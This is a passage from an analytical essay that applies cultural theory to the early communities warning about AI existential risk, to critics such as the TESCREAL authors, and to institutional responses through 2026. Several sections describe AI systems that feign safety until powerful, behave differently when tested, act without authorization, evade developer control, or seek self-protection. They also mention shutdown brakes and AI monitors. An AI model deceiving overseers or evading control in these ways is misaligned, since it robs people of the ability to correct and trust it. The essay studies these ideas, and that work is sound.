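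The same kind of explanation applies to people who weren't worried. Joy thought that scientists and engineers often fail to see the consequences of their work while they are caught up in discovery. AI researchers also had jobs and grants to protect. Adams holds that all risk is perceived, because risk concerns the future and the future exists only in the imagination. If he is right, culture shapes people's lack of worry as much as their worry. An outsider who discounts both sides for this reason still has to read their arguments.

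### Border sects as detectors

Douglas and Wildavsky ended their book by recommending strong, adaptable central institutions, arguing that nobody can prepare for a list of dangers that keeps changing. Hacking replied in The New York Review of Books that this didn't follow from anything they had shown. He thought they could equally well have concluded that a world of fast-changing technology needs "endlessly proliferating border sects" to "force new dangers into our consciousness before we are destroyed".

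His idea works even if each sect is a poor judge. Suppose twenty small groups each warn of a different danger, and one of them is right about something nobody else has noticed. Each warning then has a 5 percent chance of being correct, which is a weak reason to ban a technology but a good reason to pay someone to investigate. More groups with different obsessions will watch for more dangers.

The early communities did something similar for AI, though they were not quite sects. Wiener and Good had noticed the danger forty years earlier, but it then got little attention because too few people kept bringing it up. People on the mailing lists and blogs kept discussing the question until researchers had systems on which they could test parts of it.

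False alarms also do harm. Goertzel argued that postponing AGI because of a speculative danger would delay cures for disease, and he accused the worriers of killing his grandmother. Whether such groups are worth listening to therefore depends partly on how often they are right.

The transhumanists' other great fear, which Joy shared, was runaway nanotechnology. As of 2026, nobody has built the kind of machine they feared. *The End of the World*, a computer scientist's reading list, cites articles by Richard Smalley and George Whitesides, published in *Scientific American* as early as September 2001, on why such machines were unlikely to reduce the world to "gray goo". The warning was conditional on someone inventing the machines, so the lack of a disaster doesn't refute it, but the danger was clearly less pressing than they thought.

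The rationalists seem to have noticed this. In LessWrong's surveys, far fewer of them named nanotechnology than AI as the most likely catastrophe. A change in the arguments can explain why concern about nanotechnology faded while concern about AI lasted. A sect's needs can't explain it, because both dangers are vast, hidden and irreversible, and either would have served a sect equally well.

Other warnings have had mixed results. The engineered pandemic that LessWrong's readers feared most has not happened. Opponents of nuclear power were right that a reactor could fail disastrously, as one did at Chernobyl in 1986, but the Seabrook plant that the Clamshell Alliance tried to stop has run since 1990 without such an accident. The warning about AI is unresolved, because AI agents have acted without authorization but have caused no catastrophe.

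These examples are too few to show how often such warnings prove right. A proper count would have to include the forgotten groups whose feared dangers never materialized. Leaving them out makes small, alarmed groups look more reliable than they are.

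## How the origin shaped the way the danger was described

The early carriers wrote most of the early descriptions of AI risk, and the first half of premise 6 is that their origin shaped those descriptions. Some features, such as the danger's size, would appear whoever was writing. Writers who had no such group around them help to separate these features from the ones that came from the carriers' origin. If Alan Turing or Norbert Wiener described a feature decades before the mailing lists existed, it didn't originate on the lists.

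### Vast, irreversible and hidden

The first communities to worry about AI risk always described the danger as enormous. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the Singularity Institute, warned that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" of the kind I. J. Good had foreseen could "destroy everything we value". But the argument implies a danger of this scale whoever makes it. Turing had reached a similar conclusion in 1951, arguing in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

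Bostrom made irreversibility part of the definition of existential risk. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover, and counted a risk as existential only if it is both global and terminal. He classed a stolen car as personal and endurable, a genocide as local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer, a typical environmentalist concern, as global but endurable.

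Yudkowsky was less absolute in 2001, when he designed a brake for an AI that rewrites itself. The programmers would count the changes the AI had made since they last looked at it. After 50,000 unwatched changes, the AI would stop improving itself and call them. After 51,000 it would save its work and shut down, and after 51,050 ordinary code would shut it down if it was still running. He admitted that this was a makeshift, but he thought it a fairly routine programming problem and recommended it for every self-improving system. Cultural theory predicts that a sect will describe a danger that makes repairs pointless, but here a leading member proposed a repair that other people's projects could install.

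The idea that the danger is hidden looks more convenient for a sect. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues suggested in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence" until they were powerful, because people would destroy an AI that showed its real goals too early. If that is right, good behavior doesn't prove that a machine is safe, and people can keep worrying however many tests it passes. The danger Wiener described was hidden in a milder sense, since his missile machine followed the wrong rules without pretending to follow the right ones.

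The group may therefore have added the pretense, but the idea isn't strange. Embezzlers also behave well until they have access to the money, and an auditor doesn't need to belong to a sect to notice this. Yudkowsky and colleagues also described evidence that might reassure them. They wrote that nobody could tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it was searching for winning positions. They hoped to check an AI's motives in the same way, however it behaved.

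### When the danger would arrive

Steve Rayner thought that people in small groups of equals come to expect doomsday or paradise soon. The short timetable for superintelligence that Yudkowsky gave in 1999 fits this, although he was looking forward to it at the time.

The predicted dates moved later once the Singularity Institute saw AI as the main danger. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, so nobody could be very confident that one would arrive in the next few decades. They still wanted to prepare for that possibility because so much was at stake. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued only for "a substantial chance" that human-level AI would arrive before 2100. Even in 2001, Yudkowsky had written that humanity would face the risk whether the first superhuman mind appeared "tomorrow or in a million years".

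None of this sounds like the short future a sect expects, but the later papers were for outsiders, and their authors may have sounded more urgent among friends. LessWrong's readers don't seem to have felt much urgency either, judging by the late dates they gave for the singularity.

### Who was to blame

Douglas and Wildavsky would expect a sect to blame greedy and powerful institutions. In 2001, Yudkowsky mentioned some technology companies that he could have accused. He noted IBM's plans for a faster supercomputer when describing the growth of computing power. He imagined a Friendly AI working for the advertising company DoubleClick and refusing to target cigarette advertisements. He saw that a company might do harm, but he expected a machine with a conscience to prevent it and predicted that "Luddites" would complain even about that.

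He blamed people who feared technology or misunderstood AI. He thought Congress would enforce unworkable rules taken from science fiction, and he preferred to trust a process in which "the smartest researchers have the most advanced projects". He also rejected Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up dangerous technologies, because the work would pass to whichever country or group ignored the ban.

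Part of his objection was arithmetical. Suppose one policy has a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 percent chance of leading to a 90 percent risk of extinction. Its total risk is 85.5 percent. A policy with a 20 percent risk is much safer, but he feared that people would reject it because they regarded every such risk as equally unacceptable. Douglas and Wildavsky did not expect such open bargaining over probabilities from people who see the world as a struggle between good and evil.

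Yudkowsky even considered how a better protest movement might, in theory, demonize AI researchers instead of AIs, and careless projects slightly more than careful ones. He thought it close to fantasy that any group opposed to technology would have the knowledge and maturity to do this. He could describe the sectarian way of blaming people, and he attributed it to his opponents.

For the next decade, writers on AI risk usually blamed human error. Bostrom's 2002 example of a badly programmed superintelligence begins with a mistake. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI by far is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Yudkowsky and colleagues titled one section of their paper "Indifference, Not Malice" and explained that a superintelligence might kill people because it had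 another use for the resources they need to live. They mainly proposed promoting AI with reliably benevolent motives, and they doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty.

Some early writing hinted at a different accusation. Bostrom worried that a few people in control of the first superintelligence might impose their own peculiar values on the world. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues also worried about an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. In their account someone profits from carelessness, but they didn't name any company.

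The accusation was explicit by March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". The change therefore came between 2010 and 2023, and counting accusations by year could date it more closely.

The simplest explanation for the change is that there was now somebody to accuse. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, openly set out to build general AI, and by 2023 the public was using their products. If sectarian organization had produced the blame, the blame should have been strongest when the groups were small and isolated. But it became common only after concern about AI had spread far beyond them.

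### The people who chose other dangers

Critics of corporate AI harms are a useful comparison because they worry about the same technology. They focus on biased software, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and some of them see talk of extinction as a distraction. The table shows each side's general tendency, though individual writers differ.

| Feature | Early writers on AI risk | Critics of corporate AI harms |
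|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | All of humanity | Particular people, such as job applicants or warehouse workers |
| **Irreversible?** | Yes | Often not, since a company can withdraw a biased program |
| **Hidden?** | Yes, because a machine might pretend to be safe | Often, because companies keep their software secret |
| **When?** | Uncertain, perhaps this century | Now |
| **Who is to blame?** | Careless builders and human bias | Companies and the people who profit from them |
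| **Remedy** | Build a safe machine first | Regulation, and less power for the companies |

The first communities to worry about AI risk chose the kind of danger that Douglas and Wildavsky expected of a sect, but the critics assign blame in a way that is closer to what they expected. Blame and remedy are better evidence of a sect than the choice of danger, so the critics fit the sectarian pattern better. This is a problem for using that pattern to explain why the first communities took up AI risk.

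The critics are not necessarily a sect. Many of them work in universities, newsrooms and charities, which have ranks and salaries, and calling them a sect because they blame companies would be the circular reasoning Douglas warned against. When a company sells biased hiring software, critics have an obvious reason to blame it. Personal experience may also have led some of them to distrust companies. Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team on the ethics of AI until she lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models.

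The two sides may also disagree more about how the world works than about who deserves protection. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to extract each speaker's conclusions and premises, fill in steps the speaker had left unstated, and label every premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value judgment. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

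This produced 1,943 conclusions, including 209 about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about AI's effect on human relationships. The researchers then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs about existential risk, 37 percent of those about jobs and 26 percent of those about relationships. So on jobs and relationships, many optimists and pessimists could both be right.

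Speakers disagreed about existential risk and jobs mostly because their forecasts and beliefs about causes differed. Values and definitions mattered more in the dispute over whether an artificial companion provides real human connection. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as they always have, while Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance.

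This is consistent with cultural theory, because the theory's four views of nature are themselves beliefs about causes. LeCun sounds like a trader who expects nature to recover from whatever people do to it, and Yampolskiy sounds like a sect member who thinks nature is fragile. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers hold their premises, so their map can't show whether those premises came from the speakers' groups. The map also covers only the guests of one podcast.

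### What the transhumanists added

LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about extinction, but the first communities to worry about AI risk defined catastrophe more broadly. Under Bostrom's definition, a danger can be an existential risk even if everybody survives, so long as it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this definition contains a particular group's values. They call the outlook behind it the "Techno-Utopian Approach" and trace it to transhumanism combined with two philosophical views:

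- Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action produces the greatest total well-being, which makes it good to bring more happy people into existence.
- Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

Together these beliefs make the future enormously valuable. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live if humanity never left Earth. An action that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. If the future includes simulated minds spread among the stars, estimates reach 10⁵⁸ lives. Numbers this large are well suited to persuading a group's members not to leave the work to others.

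The definition also has consequences that few environmentalists would accept. Bostrom used the term "crunches" for disasters in which human life continues but never becomes posthuman. One of his examples was a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and permanently stops technological progress. Douglas and Wildavsky's border sects would count that as a victory. Cremer and Kemp object that this approach would class a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

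Yudkowsky and colleagues described the stakes in a similar way. In 2010 they suggested that humans may matter to history mainly because they came first, like the first molecule that could copy itself. They wrote that the stakes were "the values of future intelligences". Turing's and Wiener's warnings did not depend on such a future, because people losing control of their machines was bad enough. The origin therefore shaped this part of the description through the members' ideas rather than their form of organization, since transhumanists in a ranked society with salaried officers could have written the same definition.

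Cremer and Kemp mainly object that the outlook is unrepresentative. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were male and the median age was in the early thirties. In another survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp think it is risky to rely on one unusual set of values when everyone's future is at stake, though they say this doesn't make the outlook wrong. They want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the question of which future would be best.

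Defenders can reasonably reply that an AI that killed everybody would be a catastrophe on almost any moral view, without any calculation about simulated minds. Cremer and Kemp accept that other moral theories give people reasons to care about extinction, such as duties to later generations, but they doubt that these theories support putting the distant future first. Defenders can also reply that the definition leaves people free to disagree about what a good future is. Bostrom's later version, in *Existential Risk*, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development" and presents the idea as a new way of thinking about sustainability. Cremer and Kemp answer that he then measures success by technological maturity, which settles much of what counts as a good future.

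The choice of definition matters most when people consider slowing down. Someone who counts only deaths may see a long delay in building superintelligence as a sensible precaution. Bostrom observed in 2002 that if "desirable" means desirable for people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because most of them would have died by then. He left open whether to define the word that way.

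Steve Fuller, writing for the IEET, a think tank with transhumanist roots, called Bostrom's view "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treated risk as a threat and not as an opportunity. Max More might have agreed, given his Proactionary Principle. The transhumanists gave AI risk its idea of a vast future, but worrying about losing that future went against much of what the Extropians had stood for.

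### LessWrong after ChatGPT

If a group's needs kept its fears in place, new evidence should not have changed those fears much. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was a test of this, because it let the public use a powerful AI system. Researchers studied 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment", comparing those from the year before the release with those from the year after.

The researchers first read a small sample closely and found two ways of writing about danger. "Abstract" posts discussed future superintelligence and human extinction, while "tangible" posts discussed present systems, usually how criminals or terrorists might misuse them. The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used a language model to measure how similar each post was to every example. A post's score for each kind was 70 percent its similarity to the closest example and 30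 percent its average similarity to all 32, and the higher score determined its category. In a check of 40 posts, the program's category matched the researchers' joint verdict 85 percent of the time.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent after ChatGPT. A smaller and less certain shift in the same direction followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The researchers found no split into two camps, since 94 percent of authors had written posts of both kinds when even doubtful classifications were counted. But only 2.3 percent had written both when the count included only posts that most clearly belonged to one kind.

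The members apparently responded to events, as Hacking thought people generally do. But about 60 percent of the posts were still abstract, and part of the rise in tangible posts may come from new vocabulary. One of the tangible example sentences is about getting around ChatGPT's safety rules, so a post that named ChatGPT would probably score higher as tangible, and no post could name it before it existed. Much of what the tangible posts describe also isn't AI risk in the strict sense, because someone still controls the machine. The usual culprit is a "bad actor" with a computer, not the careless builder of the early papers or the greedy company that the theory would lead us to expect.

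## How established institutions received the warning

Douglas and Wildavsky expected established institutions to be complacent about dangers that border groups raise. If officials or companies later take up such a danger, cultural theorists expect them to turn it into something they already know how to handle, such as a limit that inspectors can enforce or a fault that a better product can fix. The AI profession first responded collectively to the warning in 2009.

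### The panel of 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Another was Sebastian Thrun, whose team built the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was a member. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI and to consider whether research needed guidelines.

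After months of email and telephone discussion, 19 of the members met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in the same month.

Horvitz and Selman summarized the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). One subgroup had reviewed earlier writing about an "intelligence explosion". The panel was skeptical of such an explosion, a coming singularity, and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Horvitz and Selman didn't give that explanation, though they mentioned that AI researchers found the pace of their own progress somewhat disappointing. The other subgroups dealt with nearer-term issues, including privacy, malicious software that learns, and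 who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

The summary associated the radical views with futurists, novelists and film-makers, and the only futurist it named was Kurzweil, an optimist. It mentioned neither Wiener nor Good, although "intelligence explosion" was Good's phrase. A reader could easily conclude that the idea came from science fiction.

The panel was complacent in Douglas and Wildavsky's sense, but its members also knew how little their machines could do. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that robots of the time couldn't really see or hear, and that even Thrun's car drove "blind". Researchers who had spent years failing to solve such basic problems had good reason to doubt that machines would soon take over.

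The members did want more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", so that the systems would behave unexpectedly less often. Yudkowsky wanted similar research because he thought humanity's survival depended on it, but the panel treated the problem as one of engineering and left out the risk of catastrophe.

The panel also led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford University hosts (Horvitz, 2014). Planning a study to last a century is a clear example of the patience that Wildavsky saw in hierarchies.

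### Religion, cults and TESCREAL

Other critics focused more on the people giving the warning, and some compared them to a religious movement. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci pointed out that AI enthusiasts promise, without mentioning God, much of what Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers promised, including an end to suffering, a remade world and better bodies.

The post that Yudkowsky deleted from LessWrong in 2010 is a favorite example. In it, a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had heard of it and not helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them after their deaths. Other members saw the resemblance to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is so great, and some said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school.

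The comparison with religion suits Roko's post and Kurzweil's utopia better than Wiener's missile machine, which involved no promise of paradise. Rayner had made a similar comparison when he studied small far-left groups. It may describe well how some people lived with the idea of superintelligence. But many listeners take "religion" to mean "unfounded", which is the genetic fallacy.

The word "cult" is even less precise. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris offered a map of "the Cult of the Techno-Utopia". A few high-demand groups deserved the label, but outsiders learn nothing from it about the thousand or more people who read LessWrong for a few minutes a day.

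Gebru and Torres offer the most developed criticism of this kind. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a near relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their main claim. They trace the drive to build AGI to eugenics, and argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in it and that its leaders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

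They apply this to people who fear AGI as well as to people who can't wait for it. They argue that the two camps share nearly the same vision of the future, so they give alarmed researchers no credit for being alarmed.

A reader could accept part of Gebru and Torres's argument while rejecting their whole genealogy. As Jaiswal (2025) summarizes this part in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, nobody can build a system safely if its uses are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what will drive over it, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose machine might do. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

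In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label describes real similarities. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will kill people whom AI could have saved, yet both assume that AI will largely decide the future and that human minds aren't unique. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists.

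Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. In this view, whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years, not on what they believe about future generations. Brennan belongs to one of the seven movements and has an interest in saying this, but Koçak and colleagues found much the same among podcast guests.

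Critics who think the people warning about AI are dangerous can still support their remedy. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is almost all Yudkowsky has asked for in recent years.

### How the danger became official

By the time of Selman's slides, many AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed too alarmist. He now thought progress was accelerating dramatically, and he proposed limiting what AI systems can do or having separate AI programs watch over them. He also suggested "Friendly AI by design", which he credited to Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook. Other researchers were now hearing Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" associated with a professor.

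In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Horvitz and Selman signed it. The letter referred to avoiding "pitfalls" but did not mention extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a much blunter one-sentence statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, and the heads of several companies that build it.

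Laws had to be more specific. California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

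| Document | Who speaks | The danger | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's interim report, 2009 | Leading AI researchers | Unexpected behavior; radical outcomes unlikely | Research on verification, and reassuring the public |
| Open letter, 2015 | AI researchers and others | "Pitfalls" | Research on robust and beneficial AI |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | AI scientists and company heads | Extinction | The priority given to pandemics and nuclear war |
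| California's law, 2025 | A state legislature | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Published frameworks and incident reports |

The companies' frameworks work in a similar way. A company names an ability that would make its model dangerous, tests for it, and adds safeguards if the model has it. Some companies also let outside auditors run tests. This is how a hierarchy would handle the danger, with experts deciding where the safe limits lie.

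Inspectors can enforce a threshold of 50 people, but they can't enforce a rule against ending the world. A model that escapes its developer might also cause a smaller harm before a larger one. Someone who fears for the whole future of humanity may still find the threshold absurd.

These documents mostly fit the expectation that the center takes up dangers raised by the border but describes them in its own terms. The extinction statement is the main exception, since scientists and executives at the center of the industry used the border's word, "extinction." The fit is weak evidence for cultural theory, because agencies routinely set numerical limits on hazards, such as chlorination by-products in drinking water, and would presumably have treated AI the same way no matter who raised the alarm.

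### Learning from mistakes

People in markets prefer to let others try things and correct what goes wrong. Wildavsky made the case for this in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can be sure in advance how something new will turn out, so people can't act at all if they must first prove that an action is safe, a demand he called "trial without error". He also argued that preventing trials is itself dangerous, because people have fewer mistakes to learn from and old hazards that a new technology would have reduced go on doing harm.

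Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, credits Wildavsky's book with inspiring his own *Permissionless Innovation*, which argues that people should generally be free to experiment. He has set out to apply Wildavsky's approach to AI risk. That approach has much in common with More's Proactionary Principle, so an argument that many of the early Extropians would have liked is now used against the people who came out of their mailing list.

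Extinction allows no second trial, as Bostrom had pointed out in 2002, but Wildavsky's argument still has some force because most trials are small. Suppose people release fifty AI systems, one after another, and the first has a 1 percent chance of ending the world. If nobody learns anything and the risk stays the same for each release, the chance of disaster at some point is about 40 percent. If every safe release teaches engineers enough to cut the next one's risk by a fifth, the chance is only about 5 percent.

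Much depends on whether small failures teach people how to avoid a large one. AI agents have acted without authorization, causing damage that people could repair and giving developers failures to study. Goertzel's plan to raise artificial toddlers relied on this kind of learning. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected such learning to fail when it mattered most, because an AI that pretends to be safe will pass its early trials. Wildavsky wrote mainly about hazards such as chemicals and reactors, which can't recognize a test and behave differently during it.

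### What experts and voters think

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, two thirds of them academics. While 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A panel like the one of 2009 might now say that the subject deserves attention but that the people who warn most loudly about it exaggerate the risks.

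The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others saw future AI as an agent with drives of its own. The least worried were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The figure was 77 percent for "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

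Far more of these experts shared the concern than knew the vocabulary of the people who first promoted it. Learning the ideas may have made some of them worried, or they may have looked the ideas up because they were already worried. Only about 10 percent of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that Field belonged to.

The source of an argument seems to matter to machine learning researchers. Field reports that when Vael Gates interviewed about a hundred AI experts in 2022, the machine learning researchers preferred material by other machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This could be professional snobbery or a reasonable wish for claims they know how to check.

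*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 possible harms from AI, ranging from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilization. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more severe than the experts did, and a larger share of them wanted AI development to slow down. Both groups considered existential dangers less likely but more severe than economic or ethical ones. Only about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of experts thought technology companies should manage the risks.

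Cultural theorists would expect the people who build a technology to worry less than the people who have to live with it, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist. Of the 8,000 experts they invited, 120 answered, and those 120 may not be typical. Neither survey included a question about where people had heard of the danger. Asking that would be the most direct way to find out whether the origin of the warning still affects them.

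### The insiders' warnings of 2026

In September 2026 two researchers at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, warned that AI could soon lead to human extinction. A growing number of American lawmakers then called for new rules (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat said (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). The Singularity Institute and its successor had been giving a similar warning for about twenty years without causing a panic in Congress.

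Others discounted the warning because they thought industry insiders had too much to gain from AI, whereas skeptics had earlier doubted the hobbyists for knowing too little about it. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, reported growing doubts about the industry's motives. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, writing for a conservative legal blog, pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. The suspicion has some basis, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors.

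The Republican lawmakers' doubts are a little surprising, because conservative voters tend to worry about AI more than liberals do. The lawmakers may be reacting more to the prospect of regulation than to the danger.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went furthest. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that on 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and threatened "the very future existence of the human race". He wants to ban superintelligent AI and pause work on other advanced systems until there are safety rules. He blamed Congress and the billionaires who own the companies. He said that people who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust those billionaires' honesty.

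This is much closer than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 to the way Douglas and Wildavsky expected a border group to assign blame. Sanders used the center's language, though, comparing AI to unsafe toys and to restaurants that make their customers ill, both of which government agencies already police. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that he admitted his critics might be right but said he would still rather take precautions. A sect that saw only good and evil would be unlikely to make that concession.

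He also cited polls. According to the text in NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'*, 81 percent of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, and voters in 46 of 47 communities had just chosen to stop or limit new data centers. Opposition to data centers is usually about local concerns, and many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, noise or jobs rather than extinction.

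The industry's leaders are harder to place. Shortly before the speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made an announcement that Common Dreams described as halting development of the company's most advanced models. IBTimes UK described it as delaying the training of the next model while the company strengthened its safety measures. Even a delay is awkward for the theory, since people who live by competition should be the last to hold back their own product. A defender could reply that a large company is a hierarchy internally, or that some executives came from the same circles as the early carriers. Either might be true, but the theory predicts little if a company can be classed as a market or a hierarchy as needed.

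### New messengers or new evidence

Established institutions may have accepted the warning because better-placed people began to give it, or because the evidence had changed. Selman credited the evidence. He thought the main event was that machine perception had started to work, which let engineers use fifty years of other techniques on systems that could at last see and hear. He and Horvitz are useful witnesses because they led the skeptical panel and then signed the open letter after the machines had improved. Hinton gave a similar reason in 2023, when he said he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

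Better machine perception is evidence that powerful AI might arrive sooner, but it is weak evidence about whether people could control it, which was the part of the argument that the first communities to raise the warning had worked on. Researchers seem to have accepted that part, or at least become willing to discuss it, once powerful AI no longer seemed remote.

The messengers probably mattered more to Congress than the evidence did. Few lawmakers can judge a claim about machine intelligence, so they have to consider who is making it, and an employee who may have seen unreleased systems deserves more attention than a blogger. But AI agents had also acted without authorization in the months before the warnings, so lawmakers had new evidence and new messengers at nearly the same time.

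An experiment could separate the effect of an author's reputation from the effect of the argument by showing everyone the same passage and changing only the author's name. Field's survey came close by randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages, including one by Russell and one by Joy. But the passages also made different arguments, so a change of mind after reading Russell could be due to his reputation or his argument.
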